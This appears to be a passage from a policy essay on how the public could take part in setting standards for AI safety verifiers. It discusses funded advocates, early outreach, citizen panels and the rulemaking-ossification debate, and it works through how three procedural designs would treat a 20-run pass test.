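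An AI advocate would need the same two rules. It could only guess how the tests worked if it couldn't see the verifier's confidential plan, and the verifier could ignore its findings unless required to reply. The cost would be small for the companies that the FRONTIER Act covers. If five developers split a $1.5 million budget equally, each would pay $300,000, or 0.006% of $5 billion in revenue.

The office would also have to decide whose interests to represent. Utility advocates are associated with lower residential rates relative to business rates, so households may gain partly at other customers' expense. An AI advocate might have to choose between people who fear that a chatbot will help an attacker and security researchers who want it to answer their questions.

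### Earlier contact, in public

Even a well-funded comment may arrive after the main decisions. A draft recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 2018), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urged agencies to engage the public more, particularly before they publish a proposal.

The law professors Michael Sant'Ambrogio and Glen Staszewski surveyed 43 federal agencies and looked closely at 21. Agencies already had many ways to consult early, such as open requests for information and public meetings, but they did not use them systematically and did not always reach people with first-hand experience. The formal comment period often fails to reach these people too. According to White House data, nearly a third of proposed rules drew no comments in fiscal year 2018, and more than 45% drew between one and ten.

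The study described what agencies do but did not measure whether early outreach changed their rules. The main argument for early outreach is that a drafter can change a plan more easily than a finished text. It need not cost much. Before choosing what to test, a verifier could pay ten people $200 each, or $2,000 in total, to describe how they have seen chatbots fail.

Early outreach doesn't stop developers from having their own early conversations, but disclosure would let outsiders see them. Krawiec could count the meetings on the Volcker Rule because agencies published logs of them, but publishing the logs did not correct the imbalance in those meetings.

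Utility commissions go further and restrict private conversations with the parties to a case. Some of Westbrook and colleagues' interviewees complained that this also prevents short conversations that could clear up a misunderstanding. A verifier could not adopt such a restriction because it has to talk to developers to test their models. It could instead log every conversation about the content of its standard, including remarks made during contract negotiations. If five clients each raised the subject once a week and each entry took ten minutes, the log would take about 43 hours a year.

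SB 813 requires a verifier to describe in its annual report changes in its funding that affect its independence, according to the text published by GovBuddy, but does not mention meetings.

### Summaries and panels for questions of value

Many people who could judge a value choice never notice it in a technical draft. A summary can help if it states the choice and its consequences instead of only using shorter words. In a 2015 randomised trial, Nancy Santesso and colleagues compared an older format for summaries of medical research with a new one that set out benefits, harms and the quality of the evidence more clearly. About 53% of readers understood the new summaries, compared with 18% for the older ones. Readers of an AI standard face a similar task, since they have to understand a probability and what it means for them.

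A standard for a verifier could state each important number along with how often an unsafe model would still pass and what it would cost to halve that chance. An outside advocate should check these figures.

Commenters who understand a choice may still disagree about it, and they may not be representative of the public. A citizen panel recruits a small group that resembles the population, gives it time and expert evidence, and asks for a recommendation. *Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (2021), by Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, describes two such panels. In 2019, 36 people in Manchester and Coventry spent five days considering whether AI systems should be more accurate or provide better explanations of their decisions. They generally preferred accuracy in medical cases such as diagnosing strokes. For job applications and criminal justice, they valued explanations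 at least as much. The panels show that lay people can weigh a trade-off that engineering alone cannot resolve, although 36 people are too few to measure national opinion precisely.

AI companies have consulted the public too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the results. But a company that runs such an exercise chooses the questions and decides how to use the answers.

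Public bodies often act on panels' recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development reported in 2020 that in about three-quarters of the 55 panels for which it had data, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. Governments probably tend to hold panels on subjects where they are willing to act, so a reluctant verifier might carry out fewer.

Panels are too expensive for a verifier to hold one for every revision. Climate Assembly UK had a budget of about £520,000 for 108 members, or about £4,800 per member. But a government could hold a panel every year or two to set a general tolerance for error. If the panel decided that a model which fails 5% of the time should have at most a 5% chance of passing, an engineer could calculate that a model must complete 59 independent runs without a failure to pass (0.95^59 ≈ 4.8%). A commenter could then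 compare a verifier's draft with that tolerance, much as privacy groups compared private guidelines with a public rule.

### Would comment make standards too slow?

The main objection to all these procedures is that AI models change faster than a comment process. It draws on a long debate about "ossification", the claim that courts, White House reviewers and Congress have added so many requirements to rulemaking that agencies take years to finish a rule or avoid making one.

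Much of the statistical evidence goes against the strong version of this claim. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee 2012) examined the number and speed of federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found relatively weak evidence that ossification was a serious or widespread problem. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) found that agencies issued many rules from 1983 to 2006, and issued them fairly quickly. Procedural constraints may even have sped rules up, though this effect seemed to fade or reverse as a proposal got older.

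Other studies reached similar conclusions. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took. Another study, of 71 cases in which courts had sent rules back, concluded that the rulings had not significantly kept agencies from their goals. At the state level, Yackee and Yackee (2025), in *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, surveyed 1,460 agency leaders and again found that agencies were issuing many rules.

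Pierce replies in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012) that nothing in the 2012 study contradicts the claim. Pierce would judge speed by whether agencies meet the deadlines Congress sets, which they rarely do, or by the opinions of people who know each agency's work, many of whom consider the delays serious.

Both sides may be right about what they measure. Counting rules gives a corrected address the same weight as a limit on arsenic, and misses any rule that an agency was too discouraged to begin. An agency may also miss a deadline only because Congress set an unrealistic one. The studies do suggest that procedure need not halt rulemaking. They are less reassuring about AI tests, because a rule that is quick by federal standards could still be too slow for a new model.

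The comment period is often a small part of the delay. A 90-day period adds about 6% to the almost four years that the EPA took to draft a typical air-pollution standard. For a verifier that drafts a test in a month, the same 90 days would quadruple the time. If the verifier revised the test every three months, it would always have a draft out for comment.

New participants can also slow things down. One person who spoke to Westbrook and colleagues liked the variety of views intervenors bring, but said "it does slow everything down when the intervenors don't know the process".

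#### Comment after adoption

A verifier could avoid most of the delay by using a new test immediately and taking comments while it is in force. Similarly, the National Fire Protection Association can issue a "tentative interim amendment" between editions of a code, and the amendment then goes through full review for the next edition.

Federal agencies' experience shows that comments carry less weight after a rule is issued. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined major rules that agencies had issued without first publishing a proposal. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of these rules but never responded to the comments on 26 of them. Once a rule is in force, officials have less reason to revisit it, and companies may already have paid to comply.

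An expiry date on provisional tests would give the verifier a reason to answer comments. A test might lapse after 180 days unless the verifier had published its replies, with 30 days allowed for comments and 60 for replies. The licensing agency could also set different rules for tightening and weakening a test. A verifier that discovered a new kind of attack could raise the number of runs from 20 to 100 overnight, but it would have to take comments before cutting the number from 100 to 20. Some changes would be hard to classify, such as replacing 100 short conversations with ten long ones, so the agency would need a quick way to decide which rule applied.

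New questions of the same kind need not go out for comment at all, so the verifier could replace leaked ones every week.

### One draft under three designs

Suppose a verifier's draft standard lets a model pass if it gives no harmful answer in 20 runs, with unlimited retakes. As shown earlier, a model that gives a harmful answer in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of passing on the first attempt. How much an outsider's objection could change the draft depends on the procedure.

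Under **publication only**, the verifier posts the standard on its website and starts using it. A careful reader can find the number 20, but nobody has explained what it implies. This design partly passes the access test but fails on participation because the verifier does not ask for comments. A journalist might still embarrass the verifier into changing the standard.

Illinois has a version of this for audits. A developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report, according to DLA Piper (2026). This is more than the high-level summary the California committee described before the bill was signed. But the developer has some discretion over what to redact, and readers see the method only after the auditor has used it.

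**Comment with no duty to reply.** The verifier publishes the draft 30 days before using it and invites comments. Two developers write that 20 runs are plenty. An engineer writes that retakes make the test much too easy, and a parent writes that a one-in-three chance is too high. The design passes the participation test, though with few participants, but fails the response test because the verifier may adopt the draft unchanged without answering anyone. It may also fix the problem, as NIST did when it revised its voluntary guidance, but the engineer cannot make it explain its decision.

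**Funded advocates and reasoned replies.** An advocate's office receives the draft and the confidential test plan, and pays a statistician $40,000 to examine them. In its comment, the office requests 59 runs and a limit on retakes. The verifier accepts 59 runs but refuses to limit retakes, arguing that developers fix their models between attempts. The advocate appeals, pointing out that the draft doesn't require fixes, and the licensing official sends the standard back. The verifier adds the requirement and credits the comment, so this draft passes all four tests.

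| Design | Access | Participation | Response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication only | Partial | Fails | Fails | Only through outside pressure |
| Comment with no duty to reply | Passes, if readers can understand the draft | Passes, but with few people | Fails | Only if the verifier chooses |
| Funded advocates and reasoned replies | Passes | Passes for experts, while lay people still need outreach | Passes | Likelier, but not certain |

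Under the third design, a comment could still have no effect. The verifier might reply that it also runs a separate 500-turn test, which catches most of the models that the 20 runs miss. If the official found this reasonable, the number would stay at 20. That could be the right result, but the official might also uphold a weak test because the law sets no minimum. The advocate would then have to ask the government to set a minimum through a rulemaking in which the advocate had a right to comment.
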